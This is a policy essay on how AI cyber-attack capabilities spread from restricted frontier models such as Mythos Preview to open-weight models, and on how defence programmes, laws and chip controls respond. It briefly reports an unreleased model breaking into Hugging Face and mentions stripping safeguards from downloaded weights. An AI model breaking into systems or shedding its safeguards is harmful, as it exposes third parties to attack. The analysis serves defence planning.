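A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, so a lone volunteer who fixes a project's bugs one at a time could fix only about thirteen during a six-month head start. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm usually reproduced it and looked for an existing fix, which also took time. Anthropic still had 827 confirmed flaws to report.

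Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low count. Many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally have before a flaw becomes public, and some had probably patched flaws without announcing it. Both are plausible, so the May figures are a poor guide to how many flaws maintainers had fixed by the autumn.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what happened. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has disclosed, but did not update it between 22 May and roughly the end of August, according to Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, which tracks software vulnerabilities. In an early count, VulnCheck found 40 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, of which only one was explicitly credited to Glasswing. That count is weak evidence of failure, because responsible researchers keep a flaw secret until there has been time to fix it. The gap in the ledger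 is harder to excuse, since it covered most of the months when the missing patches should have appeared.

The security expert Bruce Schneier had doubts even before that gap became apparent. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the launch a "fantastic PR move", found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Some secrecy was necessary, because a detailed list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but Anthropic could have published monthly totals without naming any programs.

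Firms repairing their own code did better than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, firms used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference was largely because the firms owned the code and did not have to go through volunteers and a long disclosure process. The result suggests that many defenders could have done useful work without Mythos Preview.

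### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme put more emphasis on repairs. *Daybreak* (2026), which OpenAI published on 22 June, said that defenders already knew of more flaws than they could handle and that patching was now the bottleneck. Most approved defenders used GPT-5.5 with looser restrictions on security work. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests and scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark.

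OpenAI also let security and consulting firms, such as CrowdStrike and Accenture, build GPT-5.5 into the services they sell, which gave the firms' customers some of the benefit without direct access to the model. By then OpenAI had access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and some EU institutions.

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits set up Patch the Planet for open-source software. They pay security researchers to check each flaw, remove duplicates and test a fix before a maintainer looks at it. More than 30 projects joined, including the programming language Python. In the first five-day sprint, the researchers found hundreds of possible problems and the projects adopted dozens of patches. This approach addresses the problem Anthropic ran into. OpenAI cites research that found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten people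 wrote over 90% of the new code.

The largest repair figures come from Codex Security, OpenAI's scanning tool, which covered more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. An automatic check counted more than 500,000, but the reviewers' count is more trustworthy. Both numbers are hard to compare with Anthropic's 75 because OpenAI did not say how many of the findings were serious.

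On 10 August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak and divided it into two levels (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the filters that often block security work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for people whose job includes writing test attacks. Applicants must prove their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring.

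The new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% on its public setting and 2% with Blue access. OpenAI was testing the models' willingness as well as their skill, but the result means Blue access hardly helps defenders who need to show that a complicated attack would work.

OpenAI had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and Google had fixed at least one of them. The model had also found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

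OpenAI described the head start only as a "narrowing window". Later that month, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). By then, a Chinese company had announced an open-weight model that beat Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym.

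### When did an open-weight model catch up?

The first reports of another model matching Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, came only weeks after the first Glasswing results. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at finding flaws. The evidence was thin. On one test by the security firm Semgrep, GLM-5.2 scored 39% at spotting a common error that lets users see one another's data, ahead of two set-ups of Claude Code at 37% and 28%. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that Semgrep's own system, built for the job, scored 53% to 61%. Broader tests by CAISI, like AISI's, put GLM-5.2 level only with Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had overtaken.

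Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer in July. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested it on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both this simulation and AISI's other simulated attack. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

In mid-August, GLM-5.3 became the first open-weight model in this sequence to come out ahead of Mythos Preview on a well-known cyber test.

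| Task | Closed models | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Find known flaws (CyberGym) | Mythos Preview: 83.1% | GLM-5.3, August: 84.5% |
| Take over the simulated network | Leading US models: 28.5 of 32 steps on average | Kimi K3, July: 17 steps |
| Turn flaws in Chrome's code engine into full attacks (ExploitBench) | Leading US models: 20 of 41 on average | Kimi K3, July: none of 41 |

The top row shows a match after a little over four months, or nearly five if the lag is measured to the release of the weights, which Z.ai planned for two weeks later. That is more than a month earlier than Stamos expected. However, the developers ran the tests separately, so a difference of 1.4 points means little.

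The other two rows show that in July open models were still far behind at carrying out attacks. GLM-5.3 probably narrowed that gap, though it still trailed newer closed models on ExploitBench. Barry estimated GLM-5.3's cyber lag at six to seven months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview six months before that estimate, so GLM-5.3 may have just matched Mythos Preview or fallen just short of it.

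The best estimate is that open-weight models matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws in August and came near it at exploiting them in the autumn. Stamos's guess of six months was about right. The blog post attributed to Anthropic a range with an upper end of eighteen months, and a defender who relied on that figure would have planned for October 2027.

Different choices by the developers of open models could have made the lag longer or shorter. In October, Moonshot deliberately reduced the ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to write working attacks before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Someone with enough skill may be able to train the ability back in.

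### From a finished repair to a safe computer

A fix for a software flaw protects users only after they install it. Publishing the fix can make the wait more dangerous, because attackers can study what changed to find the flaw. Turning a patch into an attack used to require rare expertise. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on this task, the model turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks. Given 21 Windows patches, it also produced 8 attacks that took full control of a computer.

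By October, a skilled team could do the same with a downloaded model. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build Firefox attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla's rapid series of fixes in April shows how much a well-staffed team can do with early access. But by the autumn, a team that published a fix and took several weeks to ship it was giving attackers enough time to exploit the flaw before users received the fix.

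Anthropic advises installing updates faster, but organisations usually test an update first because a bad one can stop their systems working. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency within about a week. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe problems that seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. They add that rushing to fix flaws found by AI can also cause glitches.

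The National Security Agency's outage has the strongest link to AI, because the US director of national intelligence attributed it to this kind of patching. Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade and said AI was not the cause. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. So it wouldn't be fair to blame most of them on early access. But they show the risk of cutting testing from weeks to days, and a failed update could do more harm to a hospital than to most of the companies in Glasswing.

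In a joint statement on AI-powered cyberattacks, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Going beyond patching, they told company boards that having security controls was not enough and that leaders had to be confident the controls would work during a real incident. An organisation that has practised restoring its systems is better prepared to recover them, whether an attacker or a faulty update brought them down.

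### Who got the head start?

Glasswing began with some of the richest companies in the world, with good reason, since a fix to Windows or Chrome protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But a water company also has its own old equipment and unusual settings, which Microsoft can't fix for it.

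In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (August 2026), OpenAI conceded that too many defenders still lacked access. About 2,000 organisations and teams had approval to use Daybreak on 3 September, when OpenAI made its largest effort to change this. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and technical help. It planned to give priority to groups including water and electricity suppliers, local governments and small banks, and aimed for them to use the access within six months.

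That would take the work into March 2027, several months after open-weight models had caught up at finding flaws. The help would have been more useful in April, but it is still worth having because a flaw stays dangerous until it is repaired.

Access rules also hindered a defender during an emergency. When OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead, as Axios reports. Approval schemes can prevent this only if an organisation joins before it is attacked, and a small organisation may not know that it needs to.

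The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues more broadly that restrictions on access are excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. A private company that chooses which organisations may use the best defensive tool gains power over those organisations' competitors as well as over criminals. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a three-level programme that security teams can apply to join, and moved the Glasswing members into one of its levels. Access now depends less on an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

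### Was it pointless to restrict Mythos Preview?

Keeping Mythos Preview private may seem to have achieved little if anyone could download a comparable model by the autumn. Critics could also point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model that came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI note that no catastrophe followed. Schneier denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

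GPT-5.5 is good evidence that Anthropic had no long lead over OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that restricting Mythos Preview was unnecessary, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 closed and could still apply safeguards to it. The lack of a catastrophe in the following months also can't show what would have happened if criminals had gained the same ability without safeguards.

The programmer Simon Willison defended the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026), accepting that the software industry needed time to prepare. Stamos also called Glasswing "really necessary", although he expected the lead to last only six months. Their argument requires only a temporary lead. If the delay let Mozilla close hundreds of holes before attackers had a similar tool, users were safer even though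 the tool later spread.

The benefit of the restriction depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. It gained four to six months compared with publishing the weights in April. The benefit is less clear compared with selling Mythos Preview behind the best filters available, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Criminals who could get around the filters would have had the model sooner, but so would thousands of smaller defenders. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger without later figures on open-source repairs.

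The essay *a year to fix security*, by a programmer who writes as jyn, takes a position between the two camps. By the end of September, anyone could also download GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper relative of GLM-5.3, and jyn wrote that Glasswing and Daybreak were "running out of time". But the essay also argues that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, so defenders should use whatever time remains. In jyn's view, the hard part is getting the fixes onto people's machines.

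Attackers had begun using open tools by then. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. In late October, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects and his colleague Florian Brand, who follow open models closely, asked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) whether they had been wrong about the cyber risks of open weights.

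### A flaw in the mathematics

Glasswing and Daybreak dealt with mistakes in particular programs. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a weakness in some of the cryptography that many programs depend on. Cryptography uses hard mathematical problems to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. If somebody finds an easier way to solve one of these problems, every program that relies on that problem becomes less secure, even if its code contains no mistakes.

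A milder case had occurred in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks affected no system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details.

The December findings concern cryptography that currently protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

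Anthropic and OpenAI want everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses of older standards. On 2 December, the government called for a faster move, and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years' time. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier.

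Anthropic could not have handled the Glasswing flaws this way, because a maintainer has to know where a bug is to fix it. In this case, years of preparation for a different danger, quantum computers, had already produced replacement standards, which were the hardest part of the defence. A bank can switch to the new standards without learning what is wrong with the old ones, so the companies could warn everyone at once and still keep the attack secret.

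Installing it everywhere is still a huge job, and doing so can't protect messages that someone has already copied if the weaknesses turn out to affect their encryption.

Keeping the method secret won't stop another developer's model from finding the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI found them independently, which suggests that others could too, and they note that American labs are not the only ones doing research. If a rival needs the six or seven months that Barry measured for cyber ability, counting from December, it would find them in June or July 2027, just as the two companies finish their own move. But the count should start with the discoveries, which the companies place only "in recent months". They are keeping the exact dates secret, so a bank or a government outside the United States can't work out how much of its head start has already gone.

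## Do governments assess single models or the spread of capabilities?

Governments do both, but mostly in separate documents. The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers of large models. National and international risk assessments cover what happens once many people have a capability, but don't require anyone to act. In the opening case, company A would have legal duties in January, and company B might have the same ones in June. Makers of hospital software would have none under these laws, even if officials had an accurate forecast of B's release.

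### Compute, capability and company size

Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. It defines these as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers must make these models safe and secure. For models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, developers have only transparency and copyright duties, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the 10²⁵ threshold covered every frontier model at the time and might later change.

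The crude number is more useful than the definition for planning against diffusion. The definition depends on "the most advanced models", which get better every few months, so an ability to attack hospital software could soon be ordinary by that standard and still be just as dangerous. The number stays the same until somebody changes it, so it would still cover B's model in June.

California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. Only developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, while smaller ones have lighter reporting duties. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimated that five to eight companies met both the computing and revenue thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic,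 Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Capability matters only afterwards, when a covered company assesses its models for catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

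New York's RAISE Act began as a separate bill from California's, but the two laws now have much the same structure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped them as part of a shift among state lawmakers from liability towards transparency, after the controversy over an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers, and that both count harm as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident. A model that helped a hundred gangs do $20 million of damage each in unconnected attacks might therefore cause $2 billion of harm without legally causing a catastrophe. One would expect this kind of harm from a capability that has spread widely.

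A compute threshold can also fail to cover developers who later match a model's capabilities with less compute. Suppose company A trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the number needed for the same result halves every nine months, as it once did for image recognition. After five months, company B would need about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is still above the Californian threshold. A developer could match A's result below that threshold after about fourteen months, but getting below the European one would take nearly four years. Followers sometimes save compute much faster than this. If B matched Kimi K2.5's estimated elevenfold saving on GPT-5, it would need 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but well below California's.

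It is even easier to fall below the size threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, because a start-up can publish a very good model before it has much revenue. Someone who downloads B's weights and removes the refusals is also unlikely to earn that much.

### When an equal model already exists

B's release does not reduce A's duties under any of the three laws. It may create duties for B, if B's model is large enough and B falls within the law's jurisdiction. EU law covers foreign developers who put their models on the EU market. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. These rules would be harder to enforce against a company with no European business.

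California's law does allow one comparison with what is available elsewhere. An analysis for the California Assembly lists an exemption for risks from information that is already public in substantially the same form, such as a textbook passage that a chatbot repeats. But the final text requires the other source to be something other than an AI model of this general kind, so a company could cite a textbook but not a rival's model. This is stricter than several of the company frameworks, in which a rival's model can count towards the baseline.

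The strictness may have little effect in practice, because the company writes its own safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and giving government bodies the power to check their claims. A company whose published framework contained a competitor clause like OpenAI's could probably loosen its safeguards under that clause and still be following its framework.

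More unusually, the EU lets developers that follow its voluntary code skip some safety work if their model is "similarly safe" to another one. Under *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a way to meet the Act's safety duties, these developers don't have to bring in independent outside evaluators, for example. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they may not have to publish summaries of their safety framework and model report either.

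The model used for comparison must already have been shown to comply with the Code. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer must show comparable benchmark results and similarities in other characteristics, such as architecture, and will usually have enough information to do this only for its own models. So the exemption mainly helps a company that releases a slightly changed version of a model it has already tested.

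The Code's rule is nearly the reverse of the competitor clauses. OpenAI's clause lets it relax a safeguard because another developer's model is dangerous and poorly safeguarded, while the Code lets a developer relax one only by comparison with a safe model. If B's model in June had no working safeguards, A could not use it as a comparison, however closely the two matched on benchmarks. This would make it much harder for developers to lower safeguards step by step, justifying each step by the last careless release.

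Developers who follow the Code still have reasons to look at other companies' models. Samwald and colleagues list market analysis and forecasts of general trends as ways to gather evidence about a risk. METR (2025) wrote a framework template, based mainly on the Code, with a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers", meaning the dates when the company expects its own models to become more dangerous. If regulators collected these dates from every developer, they would have the start of a diffusion forecast. But the dates would come only from companies that follow the Code, and the Code doesn't assign anyone to tell hospitals about them.

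CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks. Such requirements make the companies' existing approach compulsory, including its focus on each developer's own models.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as organisations. Their example of a trigger is spending more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to do so in the current one. They expected five to ten American firms to be at the frontier.

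Much of their case rests on OpenAI's release of an early version of o1 in September 2024. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the governor vetoed it later that month. o1 got better results by reasoning for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and would almost certainly have been below the threshold. A rule that counts only training compute misses these gains from inference, which Goemans and colleagues later described.

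The computing used to train a model is hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the computing a company uses to have one model write practice problems for another, or whether a failed run that engineers restart from halfway counts twice. A regulator could settle each question, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different states to settle them differently, and companies to design their training runs to stay just under the threshold.

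A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities has a different fault, because it discourages developers from testing for them. If the law applied to developer A only once A had found that its model could attack hospital software, A would have a reason to run fewer tests. Anthropic had a similar incentive under its old policy. A trigger based on annual spending doesn't create this incentive.

They compare frontier AI with drugs and banks. Regulators approve a drug as a product because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank can make a sound product risky overnight by changing how it operates, so regulators supervise the bank. Frontier AI developers seem to merit similar supervision, at least while they keep the weights and go on changing the filters, tools and monitoring around the model. The comparison fits open-weight models less well, because once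 a developer has published the weights, its later conduct makes little difference to what a criminal can do with a copy.

The proposal would help with diffusion because a covered company might have to report regularly on major new abilities in any model it is training, storing or deploying, whether or not it plans a release. Officials might then hear about something like Astra weeks before the public did. But with quarterly reports and a five-month lag, if a company discovered an ability the day after a report, officials would have only two months left when they learned of it. The paper partly addresses this by suggesting extra disclosures between regular reports when a company makes a major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability.

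The law could also cover conduct that speeds up diffusion but isn't tied to a particular model, which rules about models would miss. For example, a company might guard its weights well but let a foreign rival steal its training method, or fail to vet a new employee who leaks it.

The proposal does very little about B. If B spends $200 million a year, it is not a covered company, and it may never need to become one if the cost of matching A keeps falling. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and call it perhaps more concerning than the worry that companies will split themselves up to evade the threshold. Courts know how to deal with that kind of evasion. They write that regulating the largest firms would still be necessary, but might not be adequate, if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons.

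They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else. A second set of rules could cover firms behind the frontier for as long as there were few enough to supervise. Restrictions on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without a lot of international cooperation. They think only massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient is amply justified in such a world. This is close to Toner's position, although the paper set out to improve the regulation of developers.

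SB 53, passed two months later, is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers a company based on the size of a training run, then requires the company to have a framework for managing its risks as a whole. The paper had called this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

### Assessments that start from the danger

An assessment can start with a harm and include every model that might contribute to it, because it doesn't have to decide who a rule covers. The largest example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues. It is organised around kinds of risk, such as misuse and malfunctions, and covers open models, closed models and society's defences together. The report doesn't recommend particular policies, so a government can accept all its findings without taking any action.

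The Hoover Institution's paper gives a national government the job of finding out what enemies could do with frontier AI and countering it, as well as evaluating private companies' products. Officials who tested one company's public product with its filters on would learn little about what a hostile intelligence service could do if it had trained its own model or removed the safeguards from another company's.

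The Hoover Institution paper recommends that governments at least have the independent capacity to evaluate the dangers of open-weight models before deployment. American officials can ask an American company for early access, but they have no obvious way to make a Chinese company hand over an unpublished model. Once a model is published, testing it can only inform defence, which is how CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 and the British institute's lag tests are useful. The paper also proposes three circles of international cooperation: close allies working on defence, countries that produce AI, and the wider community worried about the risks. Cooperation among the producing countries would matter most for testing models before release.

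A third assessment, Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), came out of workshops that more than 300 people attended. It borrows a formula from national security:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Threat covers who might cause harm, what they want and what they can do. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. To apply the formula to the hospitals with invented numbers, suppose gangs attempt 20 serious attacks a year, 30 per cent succeed, and each successful attack costs $10 million.

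| Situation | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Cost of each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before B's release | 20 | 30% | $10 million | $60 million |
| After B's release | 40 | 30% | $10 million | $120 million |
| After B's release, software repaired | 40 | 15% | $10 million | $60 million |
| The same, with offline backups | 40 | 15% | $5 million | $30 million |

A's filters limit the first factor by keeping down the number of capable attackers. Once B's weights are public, A can do little more about that factor, but hospitals can still reduce the other two. In this example, their expected loss halves even though the number of attacks doubles.

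Multiplying the factors makes the result look tidier than it would be. Gangs would pick the hospitals that hadn't finished their repairs, so the share of attacks that succeed might not fall by half, though good backups might deter some gangs from trying. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI can increase all three factors at once, by giving attackers more ability, adding opaque systems that fail in new ways, and leaving less time to respond. If each factor rose by half, the expected loss would more than triple.

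Its recommendations cover the whole formula, including securing models and controlling access to them, delaying broad access to abilities that favour attackers while defenders put AI to use, and preparing hospitals and governments for the attacks that get through. It adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks", a reasonable warning to developers who might publish a model and leave the health service to deal with the harm. It also suggests asking whether the evidence for or against a proposed policy will arrive before the harm is locked in. If a defence takes two years to build and the lag is five months, the evidence will come too late, so a government that waits for it has in effect decided not to build the defence.

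None of the three assessments includes a deadline for action. A health ministry could use the formula to argue for backups, but it would still need money and authority to install them.

### Powers to stop a model

While those assessments were widening, American policy in 2026 moved towards closer control of individual models. In June, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) describes the order as setting up a voluntary review of models before release. By October the administration had still not published the framework for these reviews. Conner (2026) pointed out on the legal website Lawfare that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered.

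The government went further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two named models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The controls were purely model-based. Members of Congress from both parties, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026), asked what technical evaluations the decision was based on, how Anthropic could get the restrictions lifted, and whether other advanced models might face the same treatment. A day after the controls began, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. It was a weaker model, so the controls still kept stronger models from foreign users, but no American export rule applied to the Chinese company's weights.

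Three bills before Congress would give such powers a firmer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would check the models. In the opening case, A would have to wait for approval in January. If B were American, it would have to wait in June too, and the government could refuse to let it publish the weights. That refusal could matter a lot, because it would have no effect once the weights were published.

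Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent checkers, but has no binding federal safety standards. The July version scaled its duties to the developer's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model, and the very largest would also need outside verification. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A small company that published a very capable open model would have had the lighter duties, the same gap as in California.

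The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. It is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. That would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, which a licence for public release would have missed. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted one, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

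The emergency power would be available almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait for most of the other measures the bill's biggest problem. That wait is long compared with the lags measured in 2026. If an ability first appeared on the day the bill became law and spread to downloadable models in six months, anyone could download it for a year before the main rules began.

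The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. This could help or hurt defenders, depending on whether the companies behind the leader learn from its models or work independently. Suppose a limit delays company A's new model from January to April. If company B is learning from A's model outputs, its release also slips three months, from June to September, and hospitals have three more months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. If B is working independently, it still publishes in June. The lag between them then shrinks from five months to two, and defenders who were waiting for A's test result lose three months of warning. They would lose less if A told the government what it expected its next model to do.

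All three bills would apply to developers, and the power to block a model works only while its developer still controls it. The bills could give the United States more say over the first appearance of an ability and over open releases by American companies. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none would require anyone to estimate when the ability will be widely available or to have defences in place by then.

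### Buying time with chips

A government that can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model can try to make the model harder to build. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could rent the same Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. A rule aimed at this practice took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

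The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The figure is only a rough guide, because Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate the damage to officials and to play it down to investors. The loss may also not be total, since some data centres may get licences.

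Even so, it gives a way to estimate what the rule might achieve. Suppose Moonshot were the only open developer and each of its models came out about two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. The lag would range from two to eight months and average five if Moonshot released a model every six months, or range from two to fourteen months and average eight if it released one a year. With less computing power, its new models might also be further behind when they come out.

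Other Chinese open developers might lose access along with Moonshot, but an American company can publish weights whatever happens to Chinese data centres. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. So if every Chinese open-weight model had vanished that day, the lag in general ability would have grown by at most 84 days. That is a worthwhile gain, since the crews in the earlier example could repair about 400 more hospitals in that time. To gain much more time, the government would have to restrict American open releases as well.

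Enforcement is also in doubt. In early December, congressional committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang claimed he had not known about it.

Chip controls also slow Chinese models' progress in medicine and translation, not only in hacking. They lengthen what Toner calls the buffer, but they do not make anyone responsible for fixing hospitals' computer security before it runs out.

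The table sets the rule beside the other instruments.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who has the duty | Treatment of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Abilities equal to the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers offering models in the EU | Covers each large model separately; allows comparison only with a model already shown to comply |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | Covers each developer separately; a rival's model is no excuse |
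| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier model, with fuller duties for developers with large revenue | Frontier developers | Covers each developer separately |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | More than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development | The company as a whole | Could give earlier warning; misses cheaper followers |
| International AI Safety Report, Hoover Institution, Federation of American Scientists | None | Nobody | Consider dangers from many models and users |
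| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release of an advanced model | Developers, who need approval | Could stop an American open release, but not a foreign one |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier model, with duties scaled to company size in the July version | Developers | Could block a dangerous model; lighter duties for small developers |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Developers, with government evaluators inside | Could slow the leading companies; can't recall published weights |
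| US rule on remote access to chips | Advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies | Businesses that need the licences | Tries to lengthen the lag; requires no defences |

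## Which dangers still call for controls on individual models?

Controls on individual models still matter when a model could cause harm before its capabilities spread, or when defences might not be ready by the time they do. In the opening case, the hospitals have until June to prepare because company A's safeguards, in place since January, keep the dangerous ability away from outsiders. But a model that its own developer can't control might cause harm in January, or while it is still in training, even if nobody publishes its weights. A biological attack might need an open-weight release first, but the defences against it could take years to build.

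### Loss of control

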